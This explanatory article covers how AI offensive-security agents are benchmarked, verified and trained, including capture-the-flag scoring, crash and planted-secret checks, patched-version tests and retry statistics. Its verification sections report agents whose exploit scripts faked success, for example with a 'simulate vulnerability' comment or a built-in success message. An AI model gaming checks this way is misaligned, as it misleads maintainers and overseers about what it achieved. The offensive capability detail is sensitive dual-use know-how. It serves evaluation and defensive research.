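# Checking and specialised training for AI offensive-security agents

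## What is an offensive-security agent, and what counts as success?

An offensive-security agent is a language model that uses tools to search for vulnerabilities in software and networks and exploit them with little human help. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program, or in how someone set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. Exploiting it means actually doing that thing, such as reading a protected file or running a program on someone else's server. Criminals and intelligence services do this work, and so do penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and explain how they got in.

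People tried to automate this work well before language models were good at it. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines found and patched software flaws by themselves. The early systems that used language models were copilots that suggested the next step to a human operator. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes the move since then to agents that carry out the whole attack, from the first look at a target to the steps that follow the break-in.

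An autonomous agent is often wrong about its own results, and unlike a copilot, it has no user beside it to see whether each step worked. Developers can check the agent's output while it works or train its model on security tasks beforehand. Either way, they need to define a successful attack, and the definition depends on the task.

### The loop

A language model on its own only writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and runs its commands. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a repeating cycle of three steps. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains an action, typically a terminal command. The scaffold runs that command in an isolated Linux environment and collects the result, which might be a file's contents, an error message or a server's reply. The scaffold then adds the response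 and the result to the memory, and the model takes its next turn. The full record of one attempt (the model's reasoning, its actions and their results) is called a trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues' agent kept only the opening instructions and the last three rounds in memory, so a password found early could drop out of memory before the agent needed it. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 found that agents still often lose track of credentials, sessions and routes when an attack moves from one stage to the next.

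The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget, which may be a number of rounds, a number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) or a sum of money. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) ran six models on 240 practice challenges and counted any attempt that went over $3 in model fees as a failure. Such limits can strongly affect scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models through two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps and one of seven, for *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Performance rose log-linearly with computing power at run time, meaning that each doubling brought a roughly equal further gain, and the researchers saw no plateau. A low score on a small budget may therefore reflect the budget as much as the model. AISI's *Evidence for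 inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

### What success means in each kind of task

Success is easiest to define in a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a practice hacking task that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string, the flag. People have competed in these since 1993. In one Cybench challenge, the agent faces a login page that requires a one-time password. The source files expose a username and password, and a bug in how the code handles data types lets the solver bypass the one-time password. The agent's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag. The real one is on the live server, so reading the code is not enough. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct flag and scores it 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Because this score doesn't show partial progress, Zhang and colleagues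 also split each challenge into subtasks, such as naming the file that contains the bug, and scored those separately.

Reproducing a known flaw is closer to the daily work of security staff. The agent gets the code as it stood before the repair and a description of the flaw, much like an entry in the CVE catalogue (the public list of known software vulnerabilities). It has to write a proof of concept, an input or script meant to show that the flaw is real. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts a success only if the proof of concept crashes the old version and does not crash the repaired one. This patched-version test ties the crash to the flaw that the repair removed. The paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

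When an agent searches for unknown flaws, there is no answer key to check its findings against. Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 open-source projects without giving them a description of any flaw, and the agents found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Agents had found another ten by accident while trying to reproduce other flaws. A crash shows that something broke, but it takes further work to establish whether the flaw is new and whether it matters. Here the projects' maintainers made the final judgment, and they had patched ten of the flaws by the time the paper was written. A successor benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), also has agents write the repair.

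Last, an agent may have to attack a whole network. Testers set this task on a cyber range, a simulated company network that can be damaged safely. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, describe how such an attack usually proceeds. The attacker looks for exposed services, breaks into one of them (often a web application), and from there collects information, gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine. Success can mean control of a particular machine deep inside the network, or the share of stages that the agent completed. Liu and colleagues' software accepts a claimed success only if evidence from the running systems supports it. Long attacks can fail often even when each step is likely to succeed. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and the agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, with no way to recover from a mistake, it completes the attack about 35%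 of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Markovic mentions a benchmark on which complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time.

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments on checking and training:

- InterCode-CTF, from *InterCode* (2023): 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition at high-school level.
- NYU CTF Bench, by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*: 200 challenges from New York University's annual student and professional competition.
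- Cybench: 40 professional-level challenges, which took the fastest human team between two minutes and almost 25 hours.
- CyberGym: 1,507 real, since-repaired memory flaws in 188 open-source projects.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports ten faulty tasks in InterCode-CTF and excludes them, so percentage scores on that benchmark are not always based on the same set of tasks.

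### Reaching the goal and reporting the truth

"More reliable" can mean that an agent reaches its goal more often, or that fewer of the findings it reports are false. The difference matters little in a CTF, because a wrong flag fails the check against the key and takes up nobody's time. On real software, a maintainer may spend hours investigating a reported flaw that does not exist. In the studies Markovic describes, agents repeatedly treated plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked. The reviewers advise against letting the model that takes an action also judge its result.

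*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, lists success rate, pass@k (at least one success within k attempts) and false positive rate as separate metrics. Success rate and pass@k can differ widely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios but succeeded at least once on nine of them. Someone who can tell which attempts succeeded gets close to the higher figure, while someone who has to pick one at random gets the lower.

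A verifier is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an agent's claimed result. It can accept a wrong result (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of software contains 50 flaws. An agent reports 100 findings, of which 40 are real, and a verifier checks them.

| | Real flaw | No real flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 36 | 12 (false accepts) | 48 |
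| Verifier rejects | 4 (false rejects) | 48 | 52 |
| Agent never reported it | 10 | – | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 60 | 110 |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. The verifier passes 48 findings, of which 36 are real, so precision is 75%. Recall is the share of real flaws that get reported, here 36 of 50, or 72%. Without the verifier, all 100 findings would have been reported, with a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. The check nearly doubles precision, but it also rejects four real flaws that the agent had found. A verifier of this sort can't recover the ten flaws that the agent missed, so reporting those would require an agent that finds more flaws.

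The total number of flaws in real software is unknown. A team can calculate precision by checking each report, but it can only estimate recall, usually from a benchmark with already catalogued flaws.

### While the agent runs, or beforehand

Developers can improve an agent without changing its model by giving it better tools, a larger budget, more attempts or a verifier. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), another survey, cites the ENIGMA agent, whose designers gave the model a debugger and a network connection that stayed open between commands. ENIGMA achieved the best results at the time on 390 CTF challenges. Longer reasoning at run time also helps some models. Turning on "thinking" mode raised GPT-5's score on CyberGym from 7.7% to 22.0% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. A better scaffold doesn't help every model either. When Zhang and colleagues added web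 search and a fuller terminal to a plain scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.

Training changes the model itself before it meets the target. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to imitate example trajectories. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts and gets a reward when an automatic check confirms success. Shao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that CTF challenges suit this well, since a correct flag can serve as the signal. Both methods need many tasks or trajectories, and much of this data is synthetic, meaning that software or other models produce it instead of people. Skill in a related field may not carry over. When Wang and colleagues used CyberGym to test models specially trained for software engineering, none scored above 2.0%.

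In practice, the two approaches differ partly in access and cost. Anyone who can call a model over the internet can add a better scaffold or a verifier, but then pays for the extra work on every run. Training usually requires the model's weights, or the cooperation of whoever holds them, but the cost comes once. The two also share a weak point, because the same check can be used to filter findings at run time and to assign rewards in training. A false accept at run time produces one bad report, while in training it rewards the model for whatever behaviour wrongly passed the check.

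### How capable current models are

In 2024, the best models solved only the Cybench challenges that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge, and Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative about the strongest models, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the company's safety report on Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, the best results rose from about 20% in 2025 to 83% with Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes how testers have responded with harder, more realistic trials.

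They have not held for long either. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions make success on a live, defended network less certain, but they do little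 to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never got in.

Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra are more mixed. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nonetheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It reserves that level for models that can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its own results evidence for that rating, and for applying it to GPT-6 Astra as well. AISI and Irregular probably reach different conclusions partly because they define "hardened" differently.

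None of these is a specialist security model. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate from February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every 4.7 months. The next models exceeded that trend. A specialised model that outperforms the general ones in spring may well trail them by autumn, so the date of the comparison matters as much as the size of the gain.

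## How can software tell whether an attack worked?

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents are right when they report a successful attack, using a public set of small test pages, some with a deliberate flaw and some without. When a simple agent judged its own attacks, 19% of the successes it reported were real. A more elaborate agent, which tested several theories about each page, reached 42%. A verifier therefore has to look for an effect that only a successful attack would produce. Developers do this in several ways, and often combine them.

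### Planted secrets

In a CTF challenge, an attack has worked if it obtains the flag. Testers can get the same kind of evidence from ordinary software by planting a secret before the attack. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system with one such check for each class of flaw. To prove that a flaw lets outsiders run their own code, the exploit must trigger a marker function that the testers defined in advance. For a flaw that exposes files, it must read and print a file that they prepared.

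Obtaining the secret proves that the attacker gained something, but not how. An agent also passes if it reaches the secret through a different flaw or a mistake in the test setup. That is fine when any way in will do, but misleading when the goal is to reproduce one particular flaw. Comparing two strings takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in getting the software to run realistically and making sure that the agent can't get the secret without an attack.

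### Crashes

Programs in languages such as C and C++ manage memory directly, and a mistake can make them read or write outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, often with no visible effect. AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test copy of a program, turns such errors into crashes. *MallocSan* (2026) explains that AddressSanitizer surrounds each object in memory with forbidden zones, keeps a map of the bytes the program may access, and temporarily keeps freed memory from being reused to catch any later use of it. At the first forbidden access, the program stops and prints where the error occurred.

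According to LLVM's official documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, the tool doesn't produce false alarms. Anthropic's experience fits this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, all of which were real. The tool can miss errors, however, such as when a stray memory access skips over a forbidden zone and lands in another valid object. It also slows programs and increases their memory use, though this is usually acceptable in testing. The documentation gives a typical slowdown of two times, while *MallocSan* cites an average slowdown of 73% and about 3.4 times the memory use.

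A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could do anything useful with the error. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A malicious video can make the library write a few bytes where it shouldn't, but the researchers think it would be hard to turn this into a working exploit. A crash in a test program also doesn't show whether outsiders can reach the faulty code in a real installation.

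### The repaired version and the fresh copy

The patched-version test, which CyberGym uses, checks whether a crash or other sign of success comes from a particular flaw. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) reran a published benchmark of 102 attempts to reproduce catalogued flaws with the help of language models. For 30 cases that gave some sign of success, Chen could also test the repaired software, and in 20 of them the sign appeared there too. One script seemed to crash OpenSSL, an encryption library, through a known flaw, but it actually passed an empty value to an internal function, which also crashes the repaired version. A comment in the script read "simulate vulnerability". Seventeen of the 30 cases printed a success message built into the script, but 11 of those 17 failed the patched-version test. These results come from a single benchmark, so the rate elsewhere may be quite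 different.

The test can't confirm a flaw until someone has fixed it. It also needs a second working copy of the software, which Chen could not build in three further cases. A pass isn't conclusive either, because a repair that also changes other things can stop a proof of concept that never used the flaw.

Replaying an attack in a fresh copy of the target addresses a different problem, which is that an agent's earlier actions can affect the result of a later test. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, describe an agent that needed to find out whether one user could delete another user's login key. It first deleted the key as the owner, so when it tried again as the other user, there was nothing left to delete and the test was inconclusive. To avoid this, a tester restores the target to its starting state and runs only the final proof of concept.

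If an attack succeeds again on a newly installed target, its result is repeatable and doesn't depend on anything left over from earlier tests. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) reran 100 attacks that its automatic checks had accepted, each on a new installation, and confirmed by hand that all 100 achieved their effect. Manual confirmation matters because replay alone repeats any mistake in the check, so a script that passes by faking a crash will pass again. Replay also requires another installation for each test, and care with attacks that delete or change data. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) recommends that every test of such an attack bring its own data, since otherwise the result can depend on which test ran first.

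### A model's opinion

Developers can ask a language model to judge the evidence when no mechanical check can answer the question. AddressSanitizer, for example, can show that a bug is real but not that it is important. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave each report to a final Mythos Preview agent and asked whether the bug was "real and interesting", which removed valid but trivial bugs. Professional reviewers then checked the most serious findings before Anthropic contacted the maintainers. Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

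Having a model judge whether an attack worked costs less than asking an expert, and it doesn't require a running copy of the software. But the model's verdict isn't proof, because a plausible report can mislead a second model as it misled the first. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and Melo, 2026) presents a system that looks for pages and functions with missing permission checks. A model confirmed 51% of the system's findings, but it may have misjudged some of them, so that figure doesn't establish the system's precision.

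### CVE-GENIE writes a verifier for each flaw

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that combines a model's judgment with a program that runs the attack. It starts from a CVE entry and tries to reproduce the flaw. Its agents collect the public information, install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and then write a verifier for that exploit. Critics, also language models, review the work along the way. They look for shortcuts that the developers had seen in trials, such as building a mock-up of the software when the real installation fails.

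The agent that writes the verifier follows a fixed pattern. Its script prepares the target, runs the exploit unaltered, and prints a flag if it finds the expected effect. An ordinary program runs the script to check that the flag appears, and then a critic reads the script for weaknesses in its reasoning. Either step can send the script back for revision, up to five times. The verifier prints the flag itself, so the exploit doesn't have to steal it, and the flag shows only that the script's check passed. The critic's reading matters because that check may be flawed.

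Ullah and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database queries. Very deeply nested input makes the library call itself repeatedly until Python stops it with a RecursionError, and an attacker can use this to take down a service that relies on the library. The agent's first verifier ran the exploit as a separate program and printed the flag if that program failed and its output contained the word "RecursionError". A script that just printed the word and exited with a failure code would have passed. The verifier also didn't check which version of the library it was testing, and its 20-second limit could have cut off a genuine attack.

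The critic objected, and the agent wrote a better check, which first confirms that the library is older than 0.5.0, the release that fixed the flaw. It then runs the exploit inside its own process and catches the error directly, so it no longer accepts printed text as proof. Finally, to tie the error to the right library, it reads Python's record of which code was running when the error occurred and accepts the result only if the relevant sqlparse file appears there. Because the exploit and the check share a process, a deliberately deceptive exploit could still tamper with the check. CVE-GENIE relies on another critic, which reviews the exploit, to catch such tampering.

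CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. That count relies largely on the system's own verifiers. In a smaller trial, 15 of 16 correct exploits ended up with an accurate verifier, four of them after the critic prompted improvements. The critics also made false rejections, particularly when they required more detail than the other agents could supply.

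### From a suspected flaw to a proof of exploitability

CVE-GENIE works from a description of the flaw. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from code that merely looks suspicious. Language models write detectors, programs that search source code for patterns resembling known flaws. The detectors favour recall over precision. They flagged 64 of 66 known flaws in a test, but they also produce thousands of false positives.

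Agents then attempt two proofs for each candidate. A proof of vulnerability shows that the code violates a security rule, in a special copy of the software that crashes when this happens. A proof of exploitability has to work against a realistic installation, and must show that an attacker gains a concrete capability. For most capabilities, Antiproof checks this with a new random secret:

| Capability | Where the secret starts | What the verifier accepts |
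|---|---|---|
| Running code | In a script on the target that saves the secret to a file when it runs | The file exists and contains the secret |
| Reading files | In a file on the target | The agent returns the secret |
| Writing files | With the agent | The secret appears in a new file on the target |
| Making the server send requests for the attacker | With the agent | A listener receives the secret from the target, not from the agent |
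| Bypassing a login | At a gateway that releases it when a request gets through without logging in | The agent's output contains the secret |
| Disabling the service | No secret | The target crashes, stops responding or hangs |

Each check tests for a capability, so it works for many kinds of flaw. The check for code execution can cover nine of the ten types of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025. People still have to review the checks and the test installations, but they can reuse each installation for many findings.

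Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on 50 widely used open-source projects totalling 136 million lines of code. It flagged 17,574 candidates and produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability. The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 for each proof of exploitability. The share of proven vulnerabilities that the agents could exploit varied widely between projects, from 32 of 34 in the web server Tomcat to three of 180 in the operating system FreeBSD. A missing proof doesn't show that code is safe, since the agent may have failed to build an attack that another attacker could.

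The researchers chose 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers when they wrote the paper. Most of the proofs had not yet been manually reviewed, so 12 in 510 is not a success rate. Maintainers may also dispute a working attack if they think it assumes conditions that their software was never meant to withstand. The secret proves the capability, but people still have to decide whether the test installation resembles one that anybody would run.

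Ulysses, the system by Oke and colleagues, applies the same principle to web applications and separates the agent further from the verifier. The agent works on one machine, while the target and the verifier run on another. Some attacks should make the target open a connection to the attacker, so the verifier runs listeners to detect these connections. Network rules stop the agent from contacting the listeners directly, so any connection they receive must have come from the target. A planning agent proposes several attacks, other agents try them in parallel, and the verifier reports whether their evidence matches the secret it planted, without revealing that secret. The failures inform the next round of plans.

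The researchers tested Ulysses on 25 published flaws in real web applications. The agents produced verified exploits for 10 when given a public advisory that named the type of weakness and the affected component. They produced four with no advisory and three when given the output of a conventional code scanner instead. Each figure comes from one run per target, so the results without an advisory are too close to rank, but the advisory clearly helped. Oke and colleagues conclude that finding the flaw is a bigger obstacle than verifying the attack.

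They also claim 100% precision "by construction", because the pipeline reports only what the verifier accepts. That figure doesn't measure how often the verifier is right. For example, the verifier can't tell which flaw produced an effect, so when the task is to reproduce a particular flaw, Ulysses also checks that the successful request went to the expected page and used the expected kind of attack. The researchers also inspected and reran every exploit by hand.

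Neither system covers cross-site scripting, a common flaw in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. Their verifiers look for effects on the server, where such an attack may leave nothing to observe.

### Why a broken rule is harder to check than a crash

A memory error violates a rule that holds for every program, so one tool can check for it in any of them. Many other security rules apply only within a single application. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a web page that requires visitors to log in but then shows them any invoice they request, without checking that it is theirs. The server runs its code as written and doesn't crash, so a verifier can recognise the breach only if it has information about who owns the invoice.

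Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty in Graylog, an application for managing computer logs. Ordinary users were supposed to create access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, only for their own accounts, but a flaw also let them create one for an administrator. The server sends the same success message in both cases, so the message doesn't show whether an attack worked. The researchers' verifier records who made the request and whose account the token opens. It reports a success only if these are different people and Graylog issued the token. They also checked that the verifier reported no successes during legitimate use or on the repaired version of Graylog.

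Server replies can also mislead agents. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent interpreted a status code as success even though the page displayed "401 Unauthorized".

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* separates unauthorised reading from unauthorised changes, which helps because the two need different checks. To detect unauthorised reading, the tester can plant a unique marker in one user's data and check whether it appears in what another user receives. For changes, the verifier has to check the stored data. CVE-GENIE did this for CVE-2024-5129, a flaw in the Lunary application that let anyone delete a dataset without logging in. The verifier added a dataset to the database, ran the exploit, and checked whether the dataset was gone. The server's reply could not confirm the deletion, because it reported success even when the agent made up a dataset's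 identifier. The critic had rejected earlier verifiers that tested an imitation of the server. The whole reproduction took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

Accurate checks for broken rules are therefore possible. Yang and colleagues built them for 132 flaws, reviewed every attempt in their experiments, and found no false accepts or false rejects. But they had the public advisory and the repair for each flaw, and people checked each description of the rule against both. When an agent searches for unknown flaws, nobody has written the rule down. Antiproof has a model prepare the test that makes the software crash when the rule is broken, so a proof of vulnerability for this kind of flaw depends on the model understanding the application correctly.

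Agents often fail to work out who should be forbidden to do what. Across the six agents in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, this accounted for 35% of failures, more than any other reason. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23% of its attempts.

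## How much does trying again raise the success rate?

A low success rate matters less when a verifier can recognise the successes, because a tester can rerun the agent after each failure and keep the first attempt that passes. How much this helps depends on why the agent failed and whether the target allows a second attempt.

### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.23, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate in Yang and colleagues' experiment, coverage is 73% for five attempts and 93% for ten.

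In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run the agent n times on a task, count the c correct attempts, and calculate pass@k, an estimate of the coverage that k attempts would give. It is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of 12 attempts. There are 495 ways to choose four of the 12, and 126 of them contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or 75%. Putting 3/12 directly into the coverage formula gives 68%, and this shortcut is too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

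### Why measured curves rise more slowly

The prediction of 93% after ten attempts is almost certainly too high, because 23% is an average over many flaws, some much harder to find than others. For example, an agent might solve half the tasks at the first attempt on each of two invented benchmarks. Every task in the first has p = 0.5, while the second is split evenly between tasks with p = 0.9 and tasks with p = 0.1.

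| Attempts | Coverage if every task has p = 0.5 | Coverage if half have p = 0.9 and half p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

On the mixed benchmark, the agent has solved nearly all the easy tasks after two attempts, so further gains must come from the hard ones. Each failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the chance of success falls with each further attempt. Whenever tasks vary in difficulty, coverage after several attempts is lower than the formula predicts from the average p.

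*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) shows how far the gain from retrying can fall below what a uniform success rate would predict. Its agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel and succeeded on 56 in one run and 52 in a second with identical settings. If every flaw had the same 54% chance of success in each run, the two runs together would have covered about 79 flaws. They covered 63, because the agent reproduced 45 of the flaws both times. At the same rate, rerunning the 37 flaws that had failed twice would have added about 20 successes, but it added one, and further repetitions added none.

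*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents on finding flaws in mobile apps, gave each combination of app, agent and attack conditions two attempts. Of the 77 combinations that succeeded at least once, 47 succeeded both times, and 19 of those 47 involved one app, wallabag. The second success almost always involved the same flaw as the first, so a tester who wanted a longer list of flaws, and not just one way in, would have gained little from the second success.

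How much a retry helps also varies between models with similar scores. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents on repairing flaws, not exploiting them, but the arithmetic of retries is the same. Its four leading agents scored within three points of each other on a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 of the 250 tasks on all four attempts and another 44 on only some. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, solving 132 on all four and 66 on only some, so it had more to gain from retries. Its pass@4 was 79%, against 73% for GPT-6 Astra.

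Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows over much larger numbers of attempts, up to 10,000 per problem. On mathematics and programming tasks, they found that it often follows the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. In one experiment, a model tried to fix real bugs in open-source software. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. A single p of 0.159 would predict a coverage of 58% after just five attempts. A curve of Brown and colleagues' form, drawn through the results for one and 250 attempts, predicts 27%. The measured figure was 29.6%.

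Those five attempts per bug with a cheap model cost $10.80 over the whole benchmark. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed fewer bugs (26.7%). Repeated attempts can therefore be a cheap substitute for a better model, but only where the weaker model has some chance of success. The Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

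Trying again doesn't help if the model refuses every attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts on Cybench, three for each of 39 challenges.

Higher coverage is also of little use to someone who can't identify the correct attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised one model's coverage from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the share of correct answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A CTF avoids this problem because the flag identifies the correct attempt.

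### Five ways to improve an agent without outside help

For *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with little computing power and no help from experts or stronger models. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from 2024, in the scaffold made for NYU CTF Bench. They set a budget of eight GPU hours, the equivalent of running one Nvidia H100 chip for eight hours, which cost less than $36 to rent. Their five methods use this budget in different ways:

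| Method | What changes | What eight GPU hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing; the agent starts again | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each |
| Longer attempts | The limit on rounds | Five attempts of 50 rounds each |
| Rewritten instructions | The model reads its last failed attempt and adds advice to the task description | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model learns from its own successes on practice tasks | Training, then up to three attempts |
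| Redesigned workflow | The model proposes new ways to organise its planning and tool use, and keeps what scores best on practice tasks | A few redesigns, then up to three attempts |

Repeated attempts and longer attempts both raised the success rate on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, with diminishing returns. Longer attempts often stalled because the agent kept issuing the same command, and the record of an attempt could grow too long for the model to read at once.

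They tested the other three methods only on InterCode-CTF, using 54 tasks for practice and 36 for the test. The unimproved agent had an average success rate of 0.58 on a single attempt at the test tasks. Within the budget, the researchers raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, which means a success rate above about 0.81, or roughly eight more of the 36 tasks.

Part of that gain arises because the baseline counts one attempt per task, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The second measure is fair for an attacker who can check each result and try again, but it doesn't mean the agent became 40% more likely to succeed on a given attempt. The result also comes from a small set of high-school-level challenges.

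Rewriting the instructions worked best, even though the budget allowed fewer than half as many attempts as with plain repetition. It required one extra response per attempt, but it let the model use each failure to decide what to stop doing and what to try next, which plain repetition does not.

For self-training, the researchers ran the agent once on the practice tasks, collected its 33 successful trajectories, and fine-tuned the model on them. The trained model did better than the original on the test tasks, whether it had one attempt or several. A second model, trained for twice as long on the same 33 trajectories, did better still on a single attempt at the practice tasks. But with many attempts, it had lower coverage on both the practice and test tasks because its solutions had become less varied. Another attempt adds little if the model repeats the same approach. How long to train may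 therefore depend on how many attempts the agent will get.

Redesigning the workflow also raised single-attempt success, but erratically. The model's only feedback on whether a new design was better was an average score, which varied by chance from run to run.

### Targets that remember earlier attempts

Repeated attempts require a target that returns to its starting state, which Wei and colleagues call non-stateful. An attacker with a copy of a program can examine it, fail, and start over as often as the budget allows, and so can someone guessing the password behind a stolen hash (a scrambled form of the password). A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, or a website may block the address that a suspicious request came from. For these targets, the researchers allow only one attempt and compare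 methods by how often it succeeds.

An attacker who gets only one attempt can't simply try again or rewrite the instructions after a failure, so they have to improve the agent beforehand or let the attempt run longer. In these tests, extra rounds stopped helping at 40, after about 2.5 GPU hours. Self-training took 7.1 GPU hours, including the practice run and the final test. On a small budget, most of the danger therefore comes from attacks on targets that can be reset.

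Many real targets fall somewhere in between. A company's server records failed logins, but if it runs open-source software, an attacker can install the same version privately and search that copy for flaws as many times as necessary. Only the final attack has to work on the real server. The company's own settings, accounts and internal network are much harder to copy. An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit can also make one attempt at each of many similar companies.

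Cyber ranges can also be reset, unlike the networks they imitate. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. If 30% is its true success rate, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts on fresh copies would succeed. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the security team or close the route the agent had found. In that case the 30% is more relevant, and even that may be too high, because the range has no active defences and the agent starts with access to the network.

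### Larger budgets for a single attempt

The model that Wei and colleagues tested gained little from attempts longer than 40 rounds. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar result from an international testing exercise with other models, where returns on Cybench and InterCode-CTF diminished before one million tokens. One model often ran out of tokens on Cybench but did no better when the testers gave it more.

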